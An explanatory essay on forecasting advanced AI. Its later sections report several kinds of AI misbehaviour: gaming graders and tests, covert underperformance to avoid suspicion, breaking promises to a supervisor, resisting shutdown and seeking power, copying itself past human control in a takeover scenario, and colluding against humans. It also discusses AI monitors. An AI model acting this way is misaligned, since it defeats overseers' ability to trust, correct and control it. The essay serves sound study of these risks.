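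Someone who recognises the fortress should forecast a draw, however strong the program is, because every attempt to win would have to break the same defence. Such positions are rare, so this weakness hardly affects forecasts for whole games. A program can be far better than every human at a task overall and still be worse at recognising a few situations within it.

Extra skill also stops mattering once a game is simple enough. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* explains that even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. That person can also work out the good moves and so predict what the perfect player will do. Vingean uncertainty, which combines unpredictable moves with a predictable win, therefore doesn't arise. Similarly, the best chess programs draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position,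 so a further gain in skill may bring few extra wins.

The same page also warns against treating any game as closed. A machine that plays noughts and crosses is also a physical object in a complicated world. If it could use its circuits as a radio, it might offer a bystander money to punch its opponent. The example is extreme, but it shows that the number of options an agent has depends on what it can affect, which may be more than its designers had in mind.

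Unpredictable behaviour is not evidence of skill, since RandomBlue is unpredictable and still loses. Arbital points out that a program may surprise people because it searches where they would not look, even though it is less competent overall.

### What no amount of skill can predict

Some tasks are hard because of physics. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), Heninger imagines a ball bouncing between three round disks, with no friction and perfectly elastic collisions. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the disks are at least L = 5 centimetres apart. If two balls arrive on nearly the same path, the disk's curved surface sends them off in slightly different directions. By the time they reach the next disk, the distance between them has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, which is 5.

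After 12 bounces, the distance is 5¹² (about 240 million) times larger. If it started at the width of an atom, it is now 2.4 centimetres, more than the radius of a disk. One ball may hit the next disk in the centre while the other misses it. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from positioning the ball much more precisely than the width of an atom, so even an arbitrarily intelligent player could not plan further than about 12 bounces.

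Good pinball players still beat bad ones. Heninger explains that good players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up ramps that score points and bring it back, which keeps it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. Chaos is therefore a shared bottleneck only if every way of winning involves chaotic motion, as it would for an agent that had to keep the ball between the three disks.

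*The Power of Intelligence* concludes that a chaotic system offers diminishing returns to intelligence, though it notes that we can sometimes predict the system's statistics without predicting what it will do next. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* replies that this kind of argument can prove too much, since people also live among chaotic systems and still make plans that work. People can also sometimes control a system they cannot predict. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, normally swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright.

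This reply convincingly answers the claim that chaos makes superhuman planning impossible, but it does not remove the limit Heninger calculated. If a plan depended on knowing the exact weather on a particular day next year, a cleverer planner would do no better with it and would have to find a different plan.

### From Stockfish to superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares could not predict Stockfish 17's moves, but they could easily predict that it would beat them. They argue that a similar prediction is possible for superintelligence, by which they mean an AI that is better than every human at almost every mental task. The smarter AIs are, they write in their online supplement, the easier it is to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". This claim is about AIs that act in the real world, whatever their goals are. Whether those goals would conflict with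 human survival is a separate question.

Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would lose a conflict with advanced AI, and they give reasons to expect the other premises to hold. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book, summarises several of these reasons. Electronic switches work much faster than neurons, so a machine might think thousands of times faster than a person. It could also hold far more information in memory and copy itself in minutes. These advantages would help in almost any domain, so they support the premise of general competence.

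Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to have far more options than its opponents can list. They compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The regiment's officers might have prepared well for every attack they could imagine, but they could not have prepared for aircraft. Arbital makes a similar point with the example of someone from the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. That person would understand bringing in cold water from the river, but would not recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because they would not know the physics that makes it work.

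On this view, finding an obstacle on every route we can think of would not show that we are safe. In their extinction scenario, Yudkowsky and Soares give the AI several options at a step where they can, so that its success does not depend on one lucky choice. *The problem* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Soares leads, likewise argues that many pathways appear to lead to catastrophe.

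The argument is strongest where an agent can choose among many plans that would fail for unrelated reasons. If a locked door, a suspicious employee and a software update each block a different plan, a capable planner can look for a fourth. Having many plans does not help if they would all fail for the same reason.

### Is real conflict like chess?

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes his criticism. Bostrom argued that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans spectacular power over the world. Davis replies that a much larger increase came earlier in evolution without any such result. If he is right, we cannot predict an agent's power directly from its intelligence the way we can roughly predict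 a chess player's results from a rating.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in slides for a 2025 World Bank conference that "most tasks aren't like chess". He distinguishes three reasons why people cannot do a task better. In chess the limit is computation, so a machine that calculates more can play far better. In writing, the best human work may already be close to the best possible. In medical research the limit is knowledge that nobody has yet, and getting it requires experiments on real patients.

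In the option-count model, missing knowledge means that even a very intelligent agent cannot tell which of its options will work. A drug designer with fifty candidates, each with a 10 percent chance of being effective, may be almost certain that at least one would cure the disease. But if only a trial can reveal which one, the designer's first choice still has only a 10 percent chance. The more options an agent can test, the closer it gets to being almost certain of finding one that works. The forecast then depends on how long trials take and whether anyone would notice them.

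Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would get more out of existing data, run better simulations, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. It could also design technology with wide enough safety margins to work despite some remaining uncertainty. Kraus accepts that this could greatly speed up research but thinks that inventing something like microscopic self-replicating factories might still be very hard, especially for an only moderately superhuman AI. Neither side has a way to measure how many experiments a more intelligent AI could do without, so the disagreement is hard to settle from first principles.

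*AI is Not Normal Technology* uses the history of chess to warn that judgements like Narayanan's may turn out to be wrong. Chess programs had beaten several grandmasters by 1989, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. The warning is fair for tasks where people only assume that the best humans are near the limit. It is weaker for medical research, which requires slow experiments, whereas a chess program could discover good moves by calculating or by playing against itself.

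Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor also argue that AI faces something like a shared bottleneck. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, rather than when developers build it, and that many limits on its power lie outside the system. If an AI can affect the world only through access that people give it, every harmful plan needs that access. But this bottleneck depends on how well people control access. An AI that copied itself to other computers would get round it, and copying itself is one of the first things the AI does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story.

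Kraus suggests obstacles at particular points in that story. Better security at AI companies would make it harder for an AI to steal a copy of itself, and better security at biological laboratories would make it harder to start a pandemic. A laboratory's precautions block only the routes that go through it, so an AI with other options could avoid them. Kraus also proposes having cheap language models constantly review an AI's memory, outputs and emails. This comes closer to covering every route, since any long plan would have to leave traces there, but it would work only while the monitors were reliable and the AI could not run anywhere else.

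Odds chess is relevant because, in a conflict with advanced AI, humanity would start with a large material advantage, including ownership of the data centres, power stations and armies. Leela's results show that great skill can overcome a surprisingly large handicap, but not every handicap against a good enough opponent. Kaufman could estimate what a rook is worth only because Leela had played huge numbers of handicap games. No comparable record exists for estimating how much intelligence it would take to offset control of the world's electricity. Unlike Leela, a real agent could also wait and gather resources before revealing that a conflict had begun.

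There may also be more than two players. Kraus points out that billions of highly competent AI agents could exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and that many of them, like most humans, might want to stop any single agent from taking over. If several AIs of similar strength have conflicting goals, they cannot all get what they want, so knowing that each is much stronger than a human does not tell us which will succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep any of these AIs on their side, and that the AIs could make agreements that left humans out. Humans could then lose without any single AI winning. Kraus thinks that alignment may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and that it might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

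## Predicting behaviour when the AI's goal is not known

Stockfish's opponents know it is trying to win, because its programmers built it to search for winning moves. Developers don't write a goal into a language model this way. They choose a measure of success, and training adjusts the model's weights until the model scores well. If the finished model seems to pursue a goal, the developers have to infer that goal from its behaviour, and several goals may fit everything they have seen.

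Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Nobody could have told these two goals apart by watching it in training. A forecaster who had seen the agent reach the coin a thousand times would have expected it to do so again, and would have been wrong once somebody moved the coin.

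Under Vingean uncertainty, we can predict that an agent will succeed but not which moves it will make. Predicting its success requires knowing its goal. A forecaster who doesn't know the goal can look for behaviour that would help with almost any goal, or ask which kinds of behaviour training makes more common.

### Intermediate goals that most agents might share

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Nick Bostrom later developed it.

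Bostrom begins with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. We can therefore infer little about what an AI wants from the fact that it is very intelligent. He then argues that some things would make success more likely for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. He lists survival, keeping the same goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. If capable agents tend to pursue whatever makes their success more likely, we should expect an AI to pursue these things even if we know nothing about its final goal.

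In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines one AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi and another whose goal is to put the Nike logo on the face of the moon. Either would fail if somebody switched it off too soon or gave it a different goal, and either would probably get further with more energy and more computers. Omohundro expected AIs to try to survive, keep their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources, which is much the same as Bostrom's list.

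Bostrom then applies the argument to people, who might threaten an AI's plans and are also physical resources. He therefore thinks catastrophe may be the default outcome of building a superintelligence, although he hedges most of these claims. As MIRI points out, staying switched on lets an AI keep working towards almost any goal, so the argument does not need to assume that AIs have a survival instinct.

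### A decision with three outcomes

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this thesis for simplified environments. An environment is a set of states and the actions that lead from one to another. A reward function represents a goal by giving each state a number. Turner and colleagues ask how many reward functions would make each action the best choice.

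Suppose an agent can go left or right. If it goes left, somebody switches it off for good. If it goes right, it can then choose to spend the rest of its time in a workshop or a garden. The agent cares only about where it ends up, and it never values two outcomes equally. It could therefore rank the three outcomes in six ways.

| Best outcome | Number of rankings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 2 | Left |
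| Workshop | 2 | Right |
| Garden | 2 | Right |

Going right is the better choice under four of the six rankings, even though the agent has no built-in dislike of being off. This is because going right leaves more outcomes available. If the junction led to n outcomes, going right would be the better choice under n / (n + 1) of the rankings, which is 99 percent for 99 outcomes.

The proof uses the same symmetry. If a reward function makes "off" the best outcome, swapping its numbers for "off" and "workshop" means the agent should go right. Swapping the numbers for "off" and "garden" has the same effect. Every reward function that favours going left therefore has two rearranged versions that favour going right. "Most reward functions" means most of these rearranged versions, so the result does not assume that all goals are equally likely.

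Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by the best reward an agent could get from a state, averaged over many reward functions. If each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the best reward averages 1/2 once the agent is off and 2/3 at the junction, where the agent can choose the higher of two random numbers. So going right also gives the agent more power.

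The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that cared only about the next state would compare "off" with "junction", and each would be better for half of the reward functions. The environment must also be structured so that the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. The main theorems describe agents that always choose the best action, and Turner and colleagues left the extension to systems that training actually produces for later work.

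The theorem also counts possible goals without showing which ones training is likely to produce. If developers could reliably train an agent to rank "off" first whenever somebody pressed a button, it would not matter that most other rankings favoured going right.

### Would a rational agent pursue them?

Gallow objects to inferring that an agent will try to get something because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because trying would take a lot of time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk if it stopped to gather resources.

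Some people reply that resources would cost a superintelligence much less effort than they cost us. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so this reply assumes something about the AI's desires, which are supposed to be unknown. The reply still holds for time, because a machine that can do in a second what takes a person a month gives up less time for the same result, whatever else it might want to do with that time.

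Gallow makes the thesis more precise by imagining an AI whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. The AI is biased towards one of n options if it chooses that option with a probability above 1/n. Gallow finds that such an AI would be biased towards leaving less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

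A small example shows how a bias against chance can arise. Suppose the AI can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin flip between C and D, and values each of these four outcomes at a random number between 0 and 1. The coin flip is worth the average of C and D, which is high only if both are high. It is the best option about 29 percent of the time, while A and B are each best about 35 percent of the time. The AI is therefore more likely to choose A than the coin flip, but it will probably not choose A.

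Gallow's bias towards later choices agrees with the decision tree. But having more choices is different from having more resources, since an agent might keep more choices open by giving away a factory than by committing to run one. The strength of the bias also varies with the decision, from modest when there are three outcomes to very strong when there are a hundred, and Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions a real superintelligence would face.

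Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that a rational agent need not protect its goals. They reason that an agent that drops a goal is not failing to pursue one of its goals, because it no longer has that goal by the time it neglects it. One reply in the online discussion of the paper is that developers will probably build AIs that judge the future by their present goals, as people roughly do, whether or not rationality requires it. On this view, the claim that AIs will protect their goals is a prediction about how people will design them, and evidence about real systems could count against it.

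In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means to "promote" a goal. One common answer is that to promote a goal is to make it more likely to be achieved, but Sharadin doubts that this or other existing accounts can support Bostrom's argument.

An AI might also want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have some sympathy with this idea and compare AIs to states. A state that seeks power does not necessarily wipe out all its competitors, partly because it may care at least a little about the people living in them.

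### Reward hacking

A forecaster can ask which behaviour training rewards instead of counting possible goals. The forecasts of this kind with the longest record are about reward hacking. A measure of success rarely matches the task exactly, so some behaviour will score well without accomplishing what the developers wanted. A process that tries many variants and keeps the best scorers is likely to find such behaviour if it is easier to find than a real solution.

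Researchers who evolve programs on computers have seen this for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects many of their stories. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and selected them for speed, hoping they would develop useful ways of moving. Some instead grew tall and stiff, and gained speed by falling over.

In another case, Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed those that reproduced faster than their parents. After a while, reproduction sped up anyway. The organisms had evolved not to reproduce when they received the test environment's inputs, so they passed the test and then reproduced quickly outside it.

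Someone who understood selection could have warned both researchers that high scores might come from something they had not intended. It would have been much harder to predict that the creatures would fall over, or that the organisms would behave differently during the test.

Language models have since produced exploits that nobody could have listed in the 1990s. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) describes a model that found a grading script in its workspace. The script checked for a certain pattern, so the model added that pattern to a program that didn't need it. In another case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

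The forecast that reward hacking will occur has therefore held up across very different systems. However, it is too coarse to show how often or when exploits will occur, or how much harm they will do. It also depends on a gap between the measure and the task, so developers can prevent exploits by finding and closing the gap they rely on.

### Reward-seeking

A model can exploit its grader without any concept of a grader. It may, for example, have learned to skip difficult software tests because doing so raised its score. By contrast, Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeking" to describe a model that represents whatever grades it and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeker may behave well as long as it believes that good behaviour earns a high score. In training, it can look exactly like a model that does what its developers intend.

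To tell these models apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader by training it further on invented articles, papers and textbooks that presented certain claims as true. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. Both then did the same programming tasks.

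The difference between the copies is the grader gap:

Grader gap = (rate of list comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the leadership prefers them)

If the first copy used list comprehensions in 70 percent of cases and the second in 20 percent, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or realise it was being tested.

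The researchers tested the method on three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model. They had trained one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version favoured.

They then applied it to several stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as the user and the leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. Training had therefore made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

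In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, although it could finish the task only by using it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 points.

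The gap is more informative than the rates. Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises, probably because they all drew attention to honesty.

Reward hacking and reward-seeking also appear to be linked. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. That version's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned hacking less thoroughly.

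In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This was a small study of a different model, so it does not undermine the o3 result, but it is evidence against assuming that reinforcement learning always increases reward-seeking.

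### Which traits spread during training

Some researchers are trying to explain such trends with mathematics from evolutionary biology. In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same equation for reinforcement learning. The population here consists of a model's possible answers, and each training step makes some answers more probable and others less. For a trait that is visible in the answer itself, the equation is:

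ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, T is the trait's average level, and ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The covariance, Cov, is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. For example, suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and a training step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and the probability of the others by 0.8. The covariance is 0.1, and the share of answers that agree with the user rises from 50 to 60 percent.

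A trait can therefore spread even if the reward doesn't depend on it, as long as it tends to appear in answers that score well. Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a hint from the user, and rewarded only correct answers. The hints were right between 10 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. They measured how much wrong hints could change the model's answers to 512 other questions. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes.

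The equation compares a model just before and just after a training step, so it accounts for a change that has already happened and does not yet provide a long-range forecast. It is also useful only for traits that somebody has thought to measure.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies, such as reward-seeking, that work across many environments (types of task, each with its own grader).

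Suppose developers have 10,000 training steps. If they divide the steps evenly among 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them has 1,000 steps to become established. If they use 1,000 environments, it has only 10. A strategy that works everywhere, such as finding out what the grader checks, can benefit from all 10,000 steps in both cases.

In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training could likewise make reward-seeking dominant, even if it was rare at the start. However, a reader pointed out that arithmetic also works in many environments and is not reward-seeking. Carefully doing what the user asked is a general strategy too. Reward-seeking earns a higher score than honest work only where the grader's judgement differs from the intended task, so the prediction depends on how often graders make mistakes as well as on variety in training.

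A model might also come to pursue something other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. A forecaster who correctly predicts that training will favour high scores may still be wrong about what the model will do when nobody is scoring it.

### Unpredictable goals and a predictable result

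MIRI expects training to give AIs "unpredictable proxies of the training targets" as goals. Its example is our taste for sweet and fatty food, which once guided people to good nutrition and now leads many to junk food. MIRI also predicts that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, which may seem inconsistent with calling an AI's goals unpredictable.

The two claims are logically compatible. The probability of a result is a sum over all the goals the AI might have:

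P(result) = Σ P(goal) × P(result given that goal)

MIRI believes that almost every goal an advanced AI could have makes human extinction likely. If so, a forecaster can predict that extinction is likely without knowing the AI's goal. MIRI argues that power and resources help with most goals, so a capable AI would seek them and come into conflict with people.

But suppose only some goals lead to that conflict, so that the probability of disaster is 90 percent for ambitious goals, which always benefit from more resources, and 5 percent for limited ones. If nine in ten of the goals that training might produce are ambitious, the overall probability of disaster is about 82 percent. If three in ten are, it is about 31 percent. A forecaster who doesn't know what share of the goals are ambitious therefore can't be confident about the outcome.

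MIRI's argument combines the reasoning in Quirk's lottery and Yudkowsky's airport story. In it, the AI's goal is like a lottery draw, because almost any draw would be bad for us, and the AI is like the driver, because it can reach whatever destination it has. The lottery comparison is weaker, because training does not make all possible goals equally likely. The agent in the video game learned the wrong goal, but one closely related to the right one. Gallow likewise thinks it fair to suspect that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing.

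A goal close to the one intended can still be dangerous. A taste for sugar did little harm until people could manufacture sweets, and a superintelligence would also have many new options. This is a good reason not to assume that a small error in training will stay small, but it doesn't show that most such errors end in the same disaster.

The online essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* draws the opposite conclusion from the evolutionary example. It argues that people ended up with roughly the goal evolution selected for, because evolution selected them for survival and most people try hard to survive. The essay still predicts disaster because, it claims, almost all goals would lead to extinction. That prediction does not require training to produce unpredictable goals, but it does require a strong form of instrumental convergence, and Gallow found only a weak one.

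The argument also assumes that an AI has a stable goal. MIRI expects this of very capable systems, because long tasks in a changing world require an agent to keep working towards the same end despite obstacles. But Højmark and colleagues found it better to treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some settings but not others. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) similarly proposes describing models by the separate computations that influence their actions in particular contexts. If a model's behaviour comes from many such patterns, it may not have a single goal from which to predict what it will do.

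Instrumental convergence is particularly difficult to apply to reward-seekers. A simple reward-seeker wants a high score on its current task, so it has little use for resources that would arrive next month. Similarly, an agent in the decision tree that cared only about the next state had no tendency to keep its options open. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker might eventually try to take control of the reward process. A model might also seek reward only to avoid modification and so protect some longer-term goal. We cannot tell from the grader gap whether a model values reward for its own sake or is protecting another goal, although the two kinds of model could behave very differently once nobody was able to correct them.

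## What repeats when an AI model is trained again

If several goals fit the same training record, training the same model a second time might give it a different goal. Researchers can check for this by rerunning training, much as Lenski reran evolution from a single clone. Training uses random numbers, which a program generates from one starting number, called the random seed. Changing the seed changes every random choice that follows.

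The seed usually sets the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples, while the architecture, the training data and the settings of the training algorithm stay the same. Retrained models therefore differ before the first training step, unlike Lenski's populations, which began almost identical. Comparing seeds shows how much chance matters when the method is fixed, but not what a different method would produce.

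### Scores on the trained task

In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. These models are very small by current standards. Each run covered about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Runs of the same size generally ended with similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. The exceptions were two of the ten runs at the largest size, which had sudden jumps in error during training and finished with lower scores. Statistics of the weights were unusual in these runs long before their accuracy fell. But the team needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final score reliably.

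Runs with similar scores often gave different answers. Their agreement with the first run's answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For questions with four equally popular options, that means giving the same answer about 62 percent of the time.

Results for larger models are mixed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a model with 3 billion weights. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy varied greatly among eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-weight model, even when the data arrived in the same order.

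Some of the variation between training runs comes from the tests, because luck affects scores more on a short test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 runs that adapted BERT, an early Google language model, to one task. The smaller version's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but only an estimated 0.21 points would remain with an unlimited supply of questions. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all the variation came from differences between the trained models.

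### Scaling laws

Developers usually measure a language model's overall performance by its loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the scale of training. A common form is:

L = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. Researchers fit the other constants to models they have already trained. If α is 0.3, the second term is half as large for a model with ten times as many weights. A developer can therefore train several small models, fit the curve, and estimate the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it.

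The formula has no term for any circuit inside the model. It probably works for much the same reason as Lenski's fitness curve. The loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, so if a model fails to learn one pattern, it can learn another that reduces the loss about as much. Like the fitness curve, the formula also depends on conditions staying the same, so a new architecture or a different kind of training data may require new constants.

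A smoothly falling loss can hide large differences between runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five PolyPythias seeds gave to each possible next token. They measured the difference between two models' probabilities, p and q, with a standard formula that equals zero when the two are identical:

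KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)]

The runs first became more alike, as all of them learned how common each token is. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use the surrounding text and became less alike, even though every model's loss kept falling. Runs of the larger models later became more alike again, but runs of the smallest ended about as different from one another as they had started. The runs agreed well on common words, but they disagreed more about rare words at the end of training than at the beginning.

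Some internal parts do appear on schedule. An induction head is a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits the number of training steps before these heads form, U, with another simple law:

U = c × B^(−0.47) × C^(−0.59)

B is the number of text sequences in each training step, C is their length and c is a constant. Doubling B therefore reduces the number of steps by about 28 percent. The timing varied little across three random seeds, so a forecaster can sometimes predict part of the mechanism too, at least when describing it by its function.

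Mistakes can be just as repeatable. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested nine small models that differed in seed, data order or starting weights. All nine went through a stage where they did worse than chance on sentences with a repeated name.

### Abilities that only some runs acquire

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly could not.

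The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew, but the most common result jumped. If successful runs score 90 percent and failed runs score 5 percent, an increase in the share of successes from 40 to 60 percent raises the average score from 39 to 56 percent, but the most common score jumps from 5 to 90 percent. A developer who trains only one model of each size may therefore see a sudden breakthrough or steady progress, depending on the random seeds.

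Other researchers have argued that many sudden jumps appear only because of all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for an almost correct answer. Zhao and colleagues repeated their analysis with a continuous measure of error and still found the two clusters. They also found that a model must have a minimum size to gain the ability. Models with only one layer, however wide, never learned to add the longer numbers, although they were perfect on the lengths they had trained on.

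Retraining a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much. Instead, the team took Qwen2.5, an open model, and replaced the weights of its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones. They then trained it further on different mixtures of news and exam questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture.

When exam questions made up 5 percent of the data, most copies of the 0.5-billion-weight model scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10 percent the copies split into two groups, and above 20 percent all 80 scored around chance or better. Copies of a version three times larger were already consistent at 10 percent. Most weights started at the same values in every copy, so full retraining could probably vary more than this experiment shows.

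Forecasting such an ability in the next model requires estimating both the chance that a training run acquires it and how well a successful run performs. The citrate-eating bacteria posed the same problem, because one success in twelve flasks left the chance of success very uncertain.

### Equal on the test, different elsewhere

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports a well-known example of retrained models differing outside their training task. The researchers trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the standard test.

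The researchers then used sentences designed to reveal whether a model ignores grammar. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent.

All 100 copies started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of a new output layer and the order of the training examples. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) explains that the better copies used sentence structure, while the others relied on something closer to comparing the sentences' words.

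This problem is now called underspecification, after the title of a paper by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training setup is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently in other conditions. Developers then can't use that test to choose between the models.

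Newer and larger models can have the same problem. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six copies of a speech recognition model, each trained with a different random seed. Their error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those used in training, but by up to 8.57 points on another collection, Common Voice. For a model about four times larger, the ranges were 0.06 and 2.66 points. The larger model's range on Common Voice may be narrower partly because it covers only three seeds.

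Some behaviour stays the same across training runs even when the main score does not measure it. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three seeds of a model trained to reason in Greek always did so, and at similar length. But the share of questions they failed to answer in the requested form ranged from 3 to 41 percent, so stability in one kind of behaviour is weak evidence of stability in another.

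### Two ways to add on a clock

Very small networks let researchers look for different mechanisms directly. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, where 10 + 3 = 1. Their networks used 59 numbers, but the two methods the paper describes are easier to follow with 12.

Both methods begin by placing the numbers around a circle, 30 degrees apart, so that 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The Clock method adds the angles. The total is 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30, and 30 degrees is the position of 1. Because the network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, adding angles requires it to multiply them:

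cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The Pizza method avoids this multiplication by finding the point halfway between the two numbers. The halfway points for 10 and 3, 11 and 2, 12 and 1, and every other pair that adds up to 1 all lie on the same line through the centre of the circle. Each possible answer has its own line, and the lines divide the circle like a pizza. The network can find the answer from the line that the halfway point is on.

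This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7, because their halfway point is the centre, where all the lines meet. The networks compensated by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues left one Pizza network with a single circle, it gave the right answer 33 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent with three circles.

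Both kinds of network scored perfectly on the original task. But when the researchers removed circles, the Pizza network failed on pairs a certain distance apart, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on that distance. No one could have predicted this difference from the perfect scores alone.

Which method a network learned depended mostly on its design rather than on the seed alone. Networks with stronger attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, tended to learn the Clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched to it. Many networks fitted neither description. Only about a third of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy passed the researchers' strict test for arranging the numbers in circles.

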